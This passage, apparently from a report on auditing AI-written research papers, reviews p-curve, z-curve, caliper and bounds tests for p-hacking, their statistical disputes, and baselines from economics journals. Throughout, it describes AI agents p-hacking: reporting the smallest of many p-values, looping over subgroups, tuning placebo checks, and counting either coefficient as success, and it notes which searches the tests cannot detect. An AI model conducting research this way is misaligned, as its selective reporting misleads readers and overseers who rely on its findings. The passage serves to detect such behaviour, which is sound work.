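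Elliott and colleagues also found upper bounds on the curve's height and the size of its derivatives. The height bound follows from the width of a bell curve. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 corresponds to a z-statistic between 1.96 and 2.05, and at most 3.7 percent of a bell curve fits into an interval that narrow, wherever the bell curve is centred. If a collection includes its insignificant results and nobody has p-hacked, at most 3.7 percent of all its p-values should fall between 0.04 and 0.05, again apart from sampling error.

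The bounds can expose a search that the other restrictions miss. If an analyst reports the smallest of *M* independent p-values, the p-curve becomes

*M* × (1 − *G*(*p*))^(*M*−1) × *g*(*p*),

where *g* is the curve without p-hacking and *G*(*p*) is the share of p-values below *p* without p-hacking. This new curve is completely monotone whenever *g* is, so no test of its slope or curvature can detect the search. Its height can still break the bounds. For the smallest of 20 null tests, 8.4 percent of all reported p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05, more than twice the maximum. For the smallest of 200, 68 percent fall between 0.001 and 0.01, where the maximum is 28 percent.

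These comparisons depend partly on whether insignificant results are available. If a collection contains only significant results, the maximum share of p-values between 0.001 and 0.01 rises to about 36 percent, and the search through 200 tests still stands out but the search through 20 doesn't. In the search through 20, 13 percent of the significant results fall between 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 20 percent for honest tests of null effects.

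To use the restrictions, Elliott and colleagues sort p-values into bins and test whether the share in each bin differs from every permitted shape by more than chance would explain. They applied this to 49,838 t-tests from the *Star Wars* data. After they corrected for rounding, none of their six tests rejected on the full sample at the 10 percent level. When they randomly drew one p-value per paper, only the test that used curvature and bounds rejected. One rejection among six tests on a single draw is modest support for the extra restrictions. Even without p-hacking, complete monotonicity can fail because of rounding or in joint tests of more than two coefficients.

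### The 2025 dispute over p-curve

The online p-curve app uses a different version of the test from the 2014 original. In 2015 its developers replaced Fisher's logarithms with Stouffer's method, which converts each value of *p*/0.05 into a z-score and adds the scores, so that single extreme results would count for less. They also added a "half p-curve", restricted to p-values below 0.025, to catch analysts who keep searching after *p* falls below 0.05. A set of results is now judged to have evidential value if the half curve is right-skewed at the 5 percent level, or if both the full and half curves are right-skewed at the 10 percent level.

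The half curve doesn't solve the problem of an agent that reports only its smallest p-value. With no real effects and no searching, half of the p-values below 0.025 would also be below 0.0125. If the agent instead reports the smallest p-value from every 200 null tests, more than 90 percent of the reported values below 0.025 are also below 0.0125. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who developed p-curve, argued on Data Colada that such ambitious p-hacking is hard, but they were writing about human researchers.

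*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) recommends against using the tests in their current form. One objection is that a single result close to the 0.05 threshold can outweigh all the others. For example, three studies with z-statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 pass the full-curve test with a p-value of 0.048, but rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the test's p-value to 0.198. This happens because Stouffer's method gives a p-value just below 0.05 a score that grows without limit as the p-value approaches the threshold.

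They next object that stronger evidence can weaken the conclusion. A p-value that drops from just above 0.025 to just below it enters the half curve as its weakest result. In one example, the conclusion changes five times as two results steadily get stronger. They also prove that the Stouffer version is inadmissible, meaning that some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some.

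The app also estimates the average power of the studies, and Morey and Davis-Stober show that this estimate can be wrong no matter how many studies are included. In their example, true average power is 66 percent, but the estimate converges to 87 percent as studies are added. They also note that rejecting the flat curve shows only that at least one study has a real effect, while users often take it as a conclusion about the whole literature. They would keep only the original Fisher version, properly interpreted, and suggest avoiding even that until statisticians understand it better.

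Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely accepts that p-curve can behave in these ways but says it rarely does. He simulated sets of about ten studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001. The result moved in the wrong direction in at most 2.8 percent of the simulations. Adding an eleventh study with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the test's power by at most 5 percentage points, and a study with 35 percent power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to 0.05. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme p-values.

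Simonsohn defends Stouffer's method, arguing that several moderately small p-values are better evidence than an extremely small one, which may come from an error, a confound or fraud. He attributes the bias in the power estimate to studies with power of 99 percent or more, not to variation in power as such. The estimate did well in his simulations without such studies.

The sensitivity to one result matters little in a large audit of AI-written papers, where each score is one of hundreds. It matters more in a small set, and a z-statistic of exactly 1.96 is more likely than Simonsohn's 1 in 2,500 suggests, because rounding can produce one. The bias in the power estimate is a greater concern, because agents can analyse administrative datasets with millions of rows. These easily produce the very high-powered results that Simonsohn says cause the bias.

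Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who helped develop z-curve, criticised both sides in *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?*, a post on his blog, Replication Index. He accused them of choosing simulations that suited their case, and used real data instead. A large project had repeated 100 psychology studies, and its results implied that the originals had average power below 40 percent. P-curve estimated 91 percent from the original p-values. Schimmack recommends z-curve, which allows power to vary across studies.

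### Z-curve

*Z-curve 2.0* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2022) models the significant z-statistics as a mixture of seven bell curves, centred on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each representing a different level of power. Because the method ignores signs, it folds the part of each curve below zero onto the positive side, and because it uses only significant results, it then removes the part below 1.96. An algorithm finds the weights that best fit the mixture to the data. The method treats z-statistics above 6 as coming from studies with 100 percent power.

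Three quantities come out of the analysis:

- The observed discovery rate (ODR) is the share of reported results that are significant.
- The expected discovery rate (EDR) is the average power of all the tests that researchers ran, including those they did not report.
- The expected replication rate (ERR) is the average power of the tests that came out significant. It predicts how often exact repetitions with new samples of the same size would be significant in the same direction.

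In these definitions, a test of a null effect counts as having 5 percent power. Bartoš and Schimmack consider 100 tests of real effects, all with 100 percent power, and 100 tests of null effects. The tests produce 105 significant results, so the EDR is 52.5 percent. If researchers hide 50 of the 95 insignificant results, the ODR rises to 105 out of 150, or 70 percent. The gap between the ODR and the EDR measures the selection. The ERR is about 95 percent, because almost all the significant results come from real effects.

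Estimating the EDR requires extrapolating from the significant results to the missing ones. If tests have 5 percent power, researchers run an average of 20 for each significant result. In Schimmack's example, half of the significant results are false positives and half come from studies with 80 percent power. For every 100 significant results, researchers must have run about 50/0.05 = 1,000 tests of null effects and 50/0.8 = 62.5 tests of real ones, so the EDR is about 9 percent. The ERR is about 42 percent. Given 1,000 such significant results, z-curve estimated the EDR at 11 percent and the ERR at 42 percent. P-curve estimated power at 44 percent, which was close to the ERR but did not reveal that half the findings were false.

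### Soric's bound

The EDR also limits the share of significant results that can be false positives, through a formula due to the statistician Branko Soric. For a given EDR, false positives are most common when every test of a real effect succeeds. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests and 300 are significant, so the EDR is 0.30. The 700 insignificant results must then all come from null effects, and since 95 percent of null tests are insignificant, there were 700/0.95 = 737 null tests. Five percent of those, or 37, came out significant. The false discovery rate is therefore at most 37/300, or about 12 percent. In general,

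maximum false discovery rate = (1/EDR − 1) × 0.05/0.95,

and for an EDR of 0.30 this is 2.33 × 0.0526 = 0.123.

*Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) used this approach to estimate a false positive risk of 13 percent. The estimate can be far less certain in a small literature. The scoping review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* found an EDR of 0.31 for its focal results, which gives a bound of 12 percent on the false positive risk, but the confidence interval for that bound ran from 2 to 94 percent. The EDR also depended on which focal result was taken from each study. It was 0.48 using the smallest p-values and 0.10 using the largest.

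The bound also assumes that z-curve models selection correctly, with significant results reported and others possibly missing. Bartoš and Schimmack acknowledge that the estimates can be too high if researchers pick the largest of several significant z-statistics. If an agent reports the smallest of 200 null p-values, the reported z-statistics cluster around 2.9, and the best fit mixes mainly the curves centred on 2 and 3, which have 50 and 85 percent power. The bound would then be about 5 percent or less, although every finding is false.

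### Criticism of z-curve

The statistician Erik van Zwet, who had reviewed the *Z-curve 2.0* paper, objected to the method in *Concerns about the z-curve method* (2026) on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He argued that recovering the distribution of true effects from noisy z-statistics is unstable, so it needs a lot of data or strong assumptions, and that z-curve makes it harder by discarding everything below 1.96. He also objected to its assumption that the bell curves are centred at whole numbers. In *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), he added that the confidence interval for the share of null effects often collapses to exactly zero, and that slight departures from the assumptions can greatly change the EDR.

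The EDR is fragile because a few false positives can change it greatly. Suppose all 100 significant results in a collection come from studies whose z-statistics are centred on 3, which gives them 85 percent power. The EDR and the ERR are then both 85 percent. If five of the results are replaced with false positives, the EDR drops to 47 percent, because five false positives are expected from 100 tests of true null hypotheses at the 5 percent level. The ERR drops only to 81 percent. The expected number of z-statistics between 1.96 and 2.24 rises from about nine to about eleven, a difference that chance would easily hide.

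In Replication Index's *Response to van Zwet's Concerns about Z-Curve* (2026), Schimmack accepts that van Zwet found a situation in which z-curve can overestimate the EDR. In Replication Index's *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026), he replies that the simulations reveal no problem with the ERR, and he has since described the situation as an edge case that version 3.0 of z-curve resolves. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) argues that z-curve avoids the faults Morey and Davis-Stober found in p-curve, based on an assessment Schimmack requested from Anthropic's Claude. The central point is sound: z-curve fits a smooth curve to all the significant z-statistics, so one value next to the threshold cannot dominate. But this does not answer van Zwet, who objects to the extrapolation below the threshold.

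The developers' own simulations gave similar results. With 1,000 significant results, the typical error was 2 percentage points for the ERR and 6 for the EDR. With 100, the errors were 5 and 12 points. The ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals for the EDR contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, so the developers recommend widening them by 5 points on each side.

### When one agent writes every paper

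Schimmack has already applied one of these methods to a single researcher, running a p-curve on 119 studies by Leif Nelson, one of the method's inventors. Replication Index reports that 57 percent of the p-values were below 0.01 and 6 percent were between 0.04 and 0.05. For an agent, the estimates describe one system with a particular prompt, choice of topics and set of data sources, and changing any of these could change the estimates. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals will also overstate the certainty of the estimates because the agent's results are not independent.

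Suppose an agent's papers contain 300 independent significant focal results. Of these, 240 are false positives, each found by running independent analyses until one was significant. The other 60 come from studies of real effects with 80 percent power. About 173 of the 300 p-values would be below 0.025, and the count test would reject a flat curve with a p-value of about 0.004. P-curve analysis would correctly find evidential value, although four-fifths of the findings are false. The true EDR is 6 percent, the ERR is 18 percent and Soric's bound is 80 percent, so an accurate z-curve would reveal the problem.

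If the agent's operators also release the papers with null results, p-curve analysis is no more informative, because it discards those results. But readers can then compare z-curve's estimated EDR with the share of results that are significant. Suppose 400 of 1,000 focal results are significant and z-curve, fitted to those 400, estimates an EDR of 30 percent. Producing 400 significant results would then have taken about 1,333 tests, 333 more than the papers report. Since the operators released every paper, this would suggest selection inside the papers. The evidence would be weak, though, because the gap between 40 and 30 percent is only slightly larger than the 9-point typical error that Bartoš and Schimmack found with 300 significant results.

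Schimmack says that z-curve can also use the insignificant results when no selection has occurred, which removes most of the extrapolation. Releasing every paper does not rule out selection, because an agent may still have discarded regressions before writing each one. The restrictions derived by Elliott and colleagues are more useful in this case, since they apply to the whole range of p-values and don't assume that the agent reported null results honestly. They can also reveal a search for insignificance, as when an agent adjusts a placebo check until it finds no effect. If the agent does this often enough, p-values pile up well above 0.05, where their density should still be falling.

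## Simulation: how many results the tests need, and what they miss

Tests can miss p-hacking that distorts a literature if honest research could have produced the same distribution of p-values. Even when it could not, a small sample of results may not show the difference. Simulations can measure both problems because the person running them knows which results were p-hacked. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024) simulated literatures, chose how the simulated researchers p-hacked, and counted how often each test rejected the hypothesis of no p-hacking.

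### The simulated searches

Each simulated researcher has 200 observations and tests whether one variable affects an outcome. In one set of simulations, the researcher chooses which of three control variables to include. In another, the researcher chooses among three instruments. In two more sets, the researcher varies only the standard error, changing the number of time lags it allows for in one and how it groups observations into clusters in the other. Elliott and colleagues also work out the theory for a researcher who searches across independent datasets, for example by repeating an experiment on a new group of students.

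They pair each search with two rules for choosing the result. Under the threshold rule, a researcher choosing controls starts with all three and reports the p-value if it is 0.05 or less. Otherwise, the researcher tries every version with one fewer control, takes the smallest p-value, and keeps removing controls until a result is significant. If none is, the researcher reports the smallest p-value found. Under the minimum rule, the researcher runs every combination and reports the smallest p-value.

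The two rules produce the same number of false positives at the 5 percent level, since each yields a significant result whenever the menu contains one. In the theoretical examples with controls and instruments, the minimum rule exaggerates the effect more, because the search continues after the first significant result.

Each artificial literature has 5,000 p-values. A chosen share of researchers p-hack, and the others report their first analysis. The tests use only p-values up to 0.15, so they would have about 750 results if there were no real effects and no p-hacking.

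The binomial test compares the number of p-values just below 0.045 with the number between 0.045 and 0.05. The discontinuity test looks for a jump at 0.05. A slope test checks that the p-curve never rises, and a bounds test checks that it is nowhere too high or too steep. A combined test uses the slope, the curvature and the bounds. Elliott and colleagues left out caliper tests because their false-positive rate depends on the true effects, and Fisher's test because it had essentially no power against any of these searches.

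### How often the tests succeed

The table gives the power of each test when half the researchers p-hack, no real effects exist and journals publish everything. A test that cannot detect this p-hacking would still reject its null hypothesis up to about 5 percent of the time.

| Search and rule | Binomial | Discontinuity | Slope | Bounds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, threshold | 8% | 26% | 59% | 9% | 70% |
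| Controls, minimum | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Instruments, threshold | 7% | 19% | 75% | 13% | 95% |
| Instruments, minimum | 5% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Lags, threshold | 22% | 15% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
| Lags, minimum | 3% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Clusters, threshold | 9% | 24% | 13% | 6% | 22% |
| Clusters, minimum | 4% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Nearly every test fails to detect p-hacking under the minimum rule. The rule leaves the p-curve smooth and falling, so the curve can violate only the bounds, and with three controls or instruments the violation is small.

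The widely used binomial test does poorly even against the threshold rule. Searches over controls and instruments can change a p-value a lot, so the successful ones spread out below 0.05 rather than clustering just under it. Searches over lags are the exception, because adding a lag barely changes the p-value and the successful ones end just below 0.05. For the same reason, searching over lags does little damage. In the theoretical example, it raises the false-positive rate only modestly and does not bias the estimate. Choosing between two instruments, or using both, raises the false-positive rate from 5 to 11 percent and is usually harder to detect. A visible spike at 0.05 is therefore a poor measure of how much harm p-hacking has done.

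Power also depends on the true effects. For controls under the threshold rule, the combined test has 70 percent power when there are no effects, 63 percent when effects are small, and 100 percent when they are large enough that the z-statistic would average about 2 without p-hacking. With effects that large, the p-curve without p-hacking is already close to its upper bound at p-values around 0.05, so a little p-hacking pushes it above the bound. When Elliott and colleagues instead drew effects from a distribution fitted to randomised trials in economics, the combined test had 79 percent power for controls and 25 percent for instruments. Under the minimum rule, no test had power much above 10 percent for any of these effects.

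These figures may be too pessimistic for an agent that searches widely. Elliott and colleagues found that the bounds tests gain power as the number of available controls or instruments grows, and the smallest of 200 independent null p-values violates the bounds by a wide margin. P-hacking is harder to detect when the agent reports the smallest p-value from a few regressions, or from many nearly identical ones.

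The tests' power also depends on the share of researchers who p-hack. Under the threshold rule, the better tests generally gain power as the share rises. Under the minimum rule, the slope and discontinuity tests have no power even if everyone p-hacks, and the bounds tests gain some only when the share is large. To see why the bounds tests need a large share, suppose no effects exist, some papers report the smallest of 20 independent p-values, and the rest report one honest test. The share of p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 then exceeds the 3.7 percent maximum for honest research only if more than about 37 percent of the papers report the smallest of 20.

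When the simulation included strong publication bias in favour of results below 0.05, the combined test's power for controls under the minimum rule rose from 5 percent to 99.9 percent. Elliott and colleagues conclude that when p-hacking is hard to detect on its own, a rejection probably comes from publication bias. This complicates comparing journals with a platform that releases every paper its agents write. The test could reject for the human literature but not for the AI literature, even if both contained the same amount of p-hacking.

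### Slow and fast searches

These differences fit Simonsohn's distinction between slow and fast searches. In a slow search, the attempts are closely correlated, so p-values pile up just below 0.05. A fast search leaves no such pile-up because its attempts are independent. When there is no effect, the p-values of two independent tests differ by 33 percentage points on average, so a fast search will rarely stop just below 0.05.

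Independent attempts can still produce a jump in the p-curve at 0.05, depending on what the researcher reports when the search fails. Seven independent tests of true null hypotheses give a false-positive rate of 30 percent. Suppose a researcher stops at the first significant result and, if there is none, reports the smallest of the seven p-values. The p-curve is then only 17 percent higher just below 0.05 than just above it, and a very narrow window around 0.05 would contain about 54 significant results for every 46 insignificant ones. If the researcher instead reports the first analysis after a failed search, the split is about 89 to 11. An agent's successful searches are therefore much easier to detect if it reports its original null result when a search fails.

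An agent can search slowly, by adding a control after a disappointing estimate and running the regression again. It can also search fast and use the minimum rule, by writing a loop over outcomes and subgroups and sorting the output by p-value. The minimum rule is the greater concern because another run takes an agent so little effort. But this is a guess about behaviour, as is Simonsohn's suspicion that people who work with observational data mostly p-hack slowly.

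Gunsilius and colleagues found false-positive rates of 54 to 98 percent, which suggests that agents can run many tests in search of a significant result. If every individual p-value was valid, it would take about 15 independent tests to reach 54 percent and about 76 to reach 98 percent, and more if the tests were correlated. These rates do not show which rule the agents used to choose a result, but the sizes of the reported p-values would help identify it. With independent tests, half of an agent's significant p-values should be below 0.025 if it stops at the first success, and below about 0.009 if it reports the smallest of 76. Gunsilius and colleagues include a figure of p-values piling up near zero, but it illustrates their argument rather than plotting measured results.

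A log of every regression would give better evidence, because it would show whether the agent stopped at its first significant result and how far the z-statistic moved between attempts. If successive attempts estimate the same effect, the z-statistic moves by about 0.56 on average when the attempts are correlated at 0.75, as in Simonsohn's slow search, and by about 1.13 when they are independent.

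Some selection does not alter the p-values. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, one of 20 Codex runs under the default prompt counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant. Under a prompt that asked for confirming results, five of 20 did. An agent can report both coefficients accurately and still give itself two chances to claim success, and no test on the distribution of p-values would detect this practice.

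### The arithmetic of small samples

The caliper test is the easiest test to work out a minimum sample size for. With three results in the window, the most extreme outcome is that all three are significant, which happens by chance 12.5 percent of the time, so the test cannot reject at the 5 percent level. That chance falls to 6.25 percent with four results and 3.1 percent with five. The test therefore needs at least five results in the window, and with exactly five it rejects only if all of them are significant.

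Even when a sample is large enough for the test to reject, the test can have low power. With five results, it rejects only if all five are significant. If p-hacking makes 60 percent of results in the window significant, that happens only 8 percent of the time. With 20 results, at least 15 must be significant, which happens 13 percent of the time. With 100 results, the power is 62 percent.

For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of results needed in the window is approximately

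*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5)]²,

where *q* is the true share that are significant. A 60–40 split needs about 153 results, and a 55–45 split about 617. Halving the imbalance roughly quadruples the requirement.

The test has less power when only some authors p-hack. Suppose their results split 60–40 while everyone else's split evenly, and both groups are equally likely to have results in the window. If half the authors p-hack, the overall split is 55–45, and the test has about 80 percent power with 617 results in the window. With the same number of results, the power falls to about a third if a quarter of the authors p-hack, and to about 12 percent if a tenth do.

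Most results fall outside the window. If the window extends 0.1 on either side of 1.96, it would contain 5.6 percent of results from honest studies with 80 percent power and only 2.3 percent of results from studies of null effects. If it holds 5 percent of all results, an audit needs about 3,000 independent results to detect a 60–40 split and more than 12,000 to detect a 55–45 split. A thousand papers with one focal result each would supply about 50 results in the window. An audit of those papers would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 60–40 split, so finding nothing would be weak evidence against p-hacking.

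An auditor can get more results by widening the window or by including every coefficient in each paper, but both bring back the biases that narrow windows and focal results avoid. Coefficients from the same paper are also rarely independent.

### What clustering costs

Suppose each paper has *m* results in the window, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same paper in whether they are significant. The number of results needed grows by a factor of

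1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With four results per paper and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5. Detecting a 60–40 split then takes about 383 results in the window instead of 153, which requires about 7,700 in the whole collection.

Elliott and colleagues ran into this trade-off in their earlier paper, when they tested p-values that other researchers had extracted from open-access papers by text mining. In the medical and health sciences, they had about 352,000 p-values of at most 0.15 after a correction for rounding, and the slope test rejected strongly. When they drew one p-value at random from each paper, about 57,000 remained and the slope test's p-value was 0.87. In biology, the number of p-values fell from about 75,000 to 14,000 and the test's p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.99. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign that detecting p-hacking may require very large samples. Part of the change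 could also come from the random draw, which gives less weight to papers with many p-values.

Clustering is harder to overcome when one agent writes every paper, because all the results may then be correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is only 0.01, then 1,000 results in the window carry as much information as 91 independent ones, and 10,000 carry as much as 99. The total can't exceed 100 however many papers there are, so an auditor would never reach the 153 needed to detect a 60–40 split.

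This limit applies when the auditor wants to know whether p-hacking causes the uneven split. A rounding style or a habitual choice of estimator could also cause it, and because these habits recur in every paper, more papers from the same agent will not rule them out. Papers from different models, prompts and data sources might. More papers from the same agent do help if the auditor only wants to know whether this agent, with this prompt, produces an uneven split, because its habits are then part of the answer.

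### A literature with three results in the window

Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, collected 291 estimates from 42 studies of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. They centred their caliper test on −1.96 because a learning loss is a negative effect. Only three estimates, one significant and two not, were within 0.1 of that threshold, so even this collection was too small for the test at that width.

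When they widened the window to 0.5, it held 18 estimates, 11 of them significant. If each estimate were equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, 11 or more would be significant about 24 percent of the time. At a width of 0.4, 11 of 16 were significant, and their test, which clusters standard errors by study, was significant at the 10 percent level. That is thin evidence, because they tried ten widths at this threshold and clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few studies. They describe the evidence for bunching as weak at most.

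The collection has few estimates near the threshold because the studies are so large. The median sample is 50,000 pupils, and the largest is nearly 11 million. The median z-statistic is 11 in absolute value, and one reaches 1,775. Only three of the 291 estimates fall in the narrow window. At that rate, getting 153 in the window would take nearly 15,000 estimates.

The p-curve was no more useful. Sixty-one p-values were so small that the computer recorded them as zero, and about 175 more were below 0.001. A curve this strongly right-skewed is good evidence that the results are not due to chance. But it does not show whether researchers chose among specifications, because almost any specification would have been significant. As Luskova and colleagues point out, researchers with millions of observations do not need to manipulate significance, and tests based on p-values could not detect manipulation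 if it occurred.

An agent working with large administrative datasets would be in the same position. It could still choose the specification with the largest effect or the preferred sign, even if every candidate had a p-value below 0.001. Luskova and colleagues could use methods that pool estimates of the same quantity. Some of these methods found signs of selective reporting, though the preferred corrections only reduced the estimated loss from 0.14 to about 0.12 standard deviations. These methods could not be applied to a thousand papers about different policies, because the papers would have no common quantity to pool.

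### Data needs and blind spots

The power figures in this table come from the simulations without publication bias that used 5,000 p-values, half of them from researchers who p-hack. The ranges cover all four searches under the threshold rule and all the effect sizes that Elliott and colleagues tabulated.

| Test | Data needed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Caliper | About 153 independent results in the window for a 60–40 split, 617 for 55–45 | Searches that report the smallest p-value; literatures with very large samples |
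| Bunching estimator | Enough results away from the threshold to fit a curve; no general minimum | P-hacked results in the region used for the fit; a wrongly shaped curve |
| Density discontinuity | More than a caliper test; 9 to 65% power in the simulations | Searches that report the smallest p-value |
| Binomial, p-values from 0.04 to 0.05 | 1 to 40% power in the simulations | Most searches that change p-values by more than a little |
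| Combined slope, curvature and bounds | 22 to 100% power in the simulations | The smallest p-value from a short menu (14% power at most) |
| P-curve, test for right skew | About 20 independent focal results can be enough | False positives mixed with real effects; the smallest of many p-values; biased estimates |
| Z-curve | Hundreds of significant focal results; typical error in the expected discovery rate of 12 points with 100 and 6 with 1,000 | The smallest of many p-values, which resembles a result from a well-powered study |

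## Observation of human literatures: the baselines from published economics

An auditor needs to know how unevenly test statistics split around 1.96 in papers by people before judging an uneven split in AI-written papers. Economists have measured this by counting test statistics in journal articles, working papers and submitted manuscripts. The split depends on the research method, the discipline and even the number of digits that authors print.

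### Test statistics from 25 journals

*Star Wars*, the 2016 study of three leading economics journals, found two humps in the distribution of z-statistics. Roodman and colleagues later acknowledged that publication bias alone could produce this pattern. The study's successor, *Methods Matter*, covers 25 journals and is stricter about which results count. Brodeur and colleagues collected 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles published in 2015 and 2018 that used randomised trials, regression discontinuity, difference-in-differences or instrumental variables.

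*Methods Matter* includes only the coefficients that test an article's main claims, leaving out control variables, placebo tests, robustness checks and subgroup results. Two of the three authors coded each article independently, and they agreed or easily resolved their differences on 98.5 percent of the statistics. Applying the same rules to the *Star Wars* data reduced it from about 50,000 statistics to 17,518, partly because they kept only articles that used one of the four methods.

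The new distribution also has two humps, one at low z-statistics and one between 1.65 and 2.5, with a dip around 1.35. About 48 percent of the results are significant at the 5 percent level. The distribution for the five most prestigious journals is similar to that for the other twenty. In the three journals with data from both periods, the overall distribution barely changed between 2005–2011 and 2015–2018, although instrumental-variable papers seem to have become worse.

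Within 10 percent of the significance threshold, economics has 1.10 significant results for every insignificant one, a split of about 52 to 48. In earlier samples from political science and sociology, the ratio is above 2, or at least 67 to 33. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that p-hacking is much less common in economics, at least with these four methods. But the earlier samples cover 1995–2007 and 2003–2005 and include other methods, which could account for some of the difference. A 60–40 split in AI-written papers would look worse than the economics baseline but better than the political science one.

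### Differences between research methods

The pooled figure for economics hides large differences between methods. The table's third column counts results with z-statistics from 1.76 to 2.16. The fourth column comes from the simplest version of the caliper regression, which covers results within 0.5 of the threshold.

| Method | Main results per article | Significant results per 100 insignificant ones | Difference from trials in share significant |
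|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 52 | fewer than 100 | baseline (47% significant) |
| Regression discontinuity | 37 | 103 | not statistically significant |
| Difference-in-differences | 24 | 125 | about 10 points |
| Instrumental variables | 18 | 118 | about 10 points |

The differences between methods do not change when the regression controls for author characteristics such as experience and university rank, which might influence the choice of method. Controlling for the field or the journal reduces the difference between instrumental variables and trials to 7 or 8 points. The difference for difference-in-differences falls to about 5 points and is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Using only the first results table of each article raises the instrumental-variables difference to between 15 and 20 points. An auditor who compared only the first results table of each AI-written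 paper with the full human sample could therefore find a large difference that comes only from the choice of tables.

Researchers using instrumental variables can search for results that pass a second threshold. The method needs an instrument that is strongly related to the treatment, and economists usually take an F-statistic of at least 10 as evidence of this. About 12 percent of the 2,175 F-statistics in the sample are below 10, and the distribution peaks just above 10. A third of the papers report no F-statistic. An agent that tried several instruments until one passed this check would have selected on a result, but a caliper test at 1.96 does not examine F-statistics near 10, where that selection would show up.

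Simonsohn's objection that methods may differ in how much fast and slow p-hacking they involve applies to the whole table. The authors asked in reply how this could explain the difference between instrumental variables and regression discontinuity. He answered that regression discontinuity depends on decisions with large consequences, such as functional form and bin width, so searching over them would move p-values a long way and leave little bunching.

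He also thinks the methods lead authors to report different kinds of results. One regression discontinuity article in the data, about close elections and violence in Mexico, contributes eight null results for the period before the elections. These are in effect placebo tests, which the coding rules were supposed to exclude. A method whose users report many such tests will tend to have fewer results just above 1.96 than just below it, even if those users p-hack as much as anyone else.

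The authors argued that fast p-hacking in trials would require researchers to try many treatments in one round of fieldwork and discard the unsuccessful ones, which is not how trials usually work. Simonsohn replied that researchers can also choose among subgroups and outcomes. The first registration he looked up, by a well-known trial researcher, listed eight "primary" measures, including income, health and labour supply. Neither side had data on how often researchers make such choices. The table can be used to see how results split under each method, but it is weak evidence about which methods researchers use most honestly.

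### Bunching before peer review

Journal articles have passed through editors and referees, while an AI platform may release whatever its agents write, so it matters whether the human pattern comes from authors or from peer review. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur and colleagues found earlier working papers for 279 of their articles, and the distributions before and after review were very similar. But all of these papers were eventually published, so the comparison leaves out papers that were rejected and never published.

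Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, filled that gap with confidential data from the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading journal in applied microeconomics. They analysed 543 submissions from 2013 to 2018, of which editors rejected 171 without review, rejected 210 after review, and accepted 162. The sample contains 20,206 test statistics, including those from the final drafts of the accepted papers.

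The distribution of results in the initial submissions already has two humps, with bunching at the 10 and 5 percent significance thresholds. About 42 percent of the results are significant at the 5 percent level. The binomial test, which compares p-values just below a threshold with slightly smaller ones, rejects at both thresholds. The discontinuity test rejects at the 10 percent threshold (*p* = 0.004) but not at the 5 percent threshold (*p* = 0.74).

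Editors and referees then respond differently to marginally significant results. Near the 10 percent threshold, results in manuscripts that editors rejected without review are 14 percentage points more likely to be significant than results in manuscripts sent to referees. Referees tend to favor papers with marginally significant results. Near the 5 percent threshold, results in papers with a strongly positive report are 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to be significant than results in papers that the referee wanted to reject, though this estimate is imprecise.

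Accepted papers have about the same split at the 5 percent threshold as rejected ones. The difference is 4.5 points without controls and zero with the full set. The standard error is about 4 points, so the data do not rule out an effect of up to 8 points in either direction, about the size of the difference between instrumental variables and trials.

Many of these submissions had probably been rejected elsewhere and revised, and they don't include studies that the authors abandoned. In an accompanying survey of applied microeconomists, about 30 percent said that in the past five years they had stopped a study or decided not to submit a paper after finding null results. About half had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they ran, and 26 percent had chosen control variables after looking at the results. Bunching at submission can come from withholding null results or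 from selective analysis and reporting, so it shows that selection begins with authors but not how much of it is p-hacking.

### How rounding creates a false pile-up

Most economics papers print a coefficient and a standard error, not a z-statistic. In *Methods Matter*, 91 percent of the results came in this form, so the researchers divided the coefficient by the standard error to get the z-statistic. When a table shows a coefficient of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2, but the unrounded coefficient could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, and the unrounded standard error from 0.005 to 0.015. The true z-statistic could therefore be anywhere from 0.015/0.015 = 1 to 0.025/0.005 = 5.

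More digits narrow the range. If the table shows 0.020 and 0.010, the true ratio lies between 1.86 and 2.16. What matters is the number of significant digits in the standard error, not the number of decimal places. Kranz and Pütz (2024), in *RoundingMatters*, the manual for their software, measure this with the significand, which is the significant digits read as a whole number. A standard error of 0.012 has a significand of 12. If both numbers have the same number of decimal places, a printed ratio *z* and a significand *s* mean that the true ratio lies between

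(*zs* − 0.5)/(*s* + 0.5) and (*zs* + 0.5)/(*s* − 0.5).

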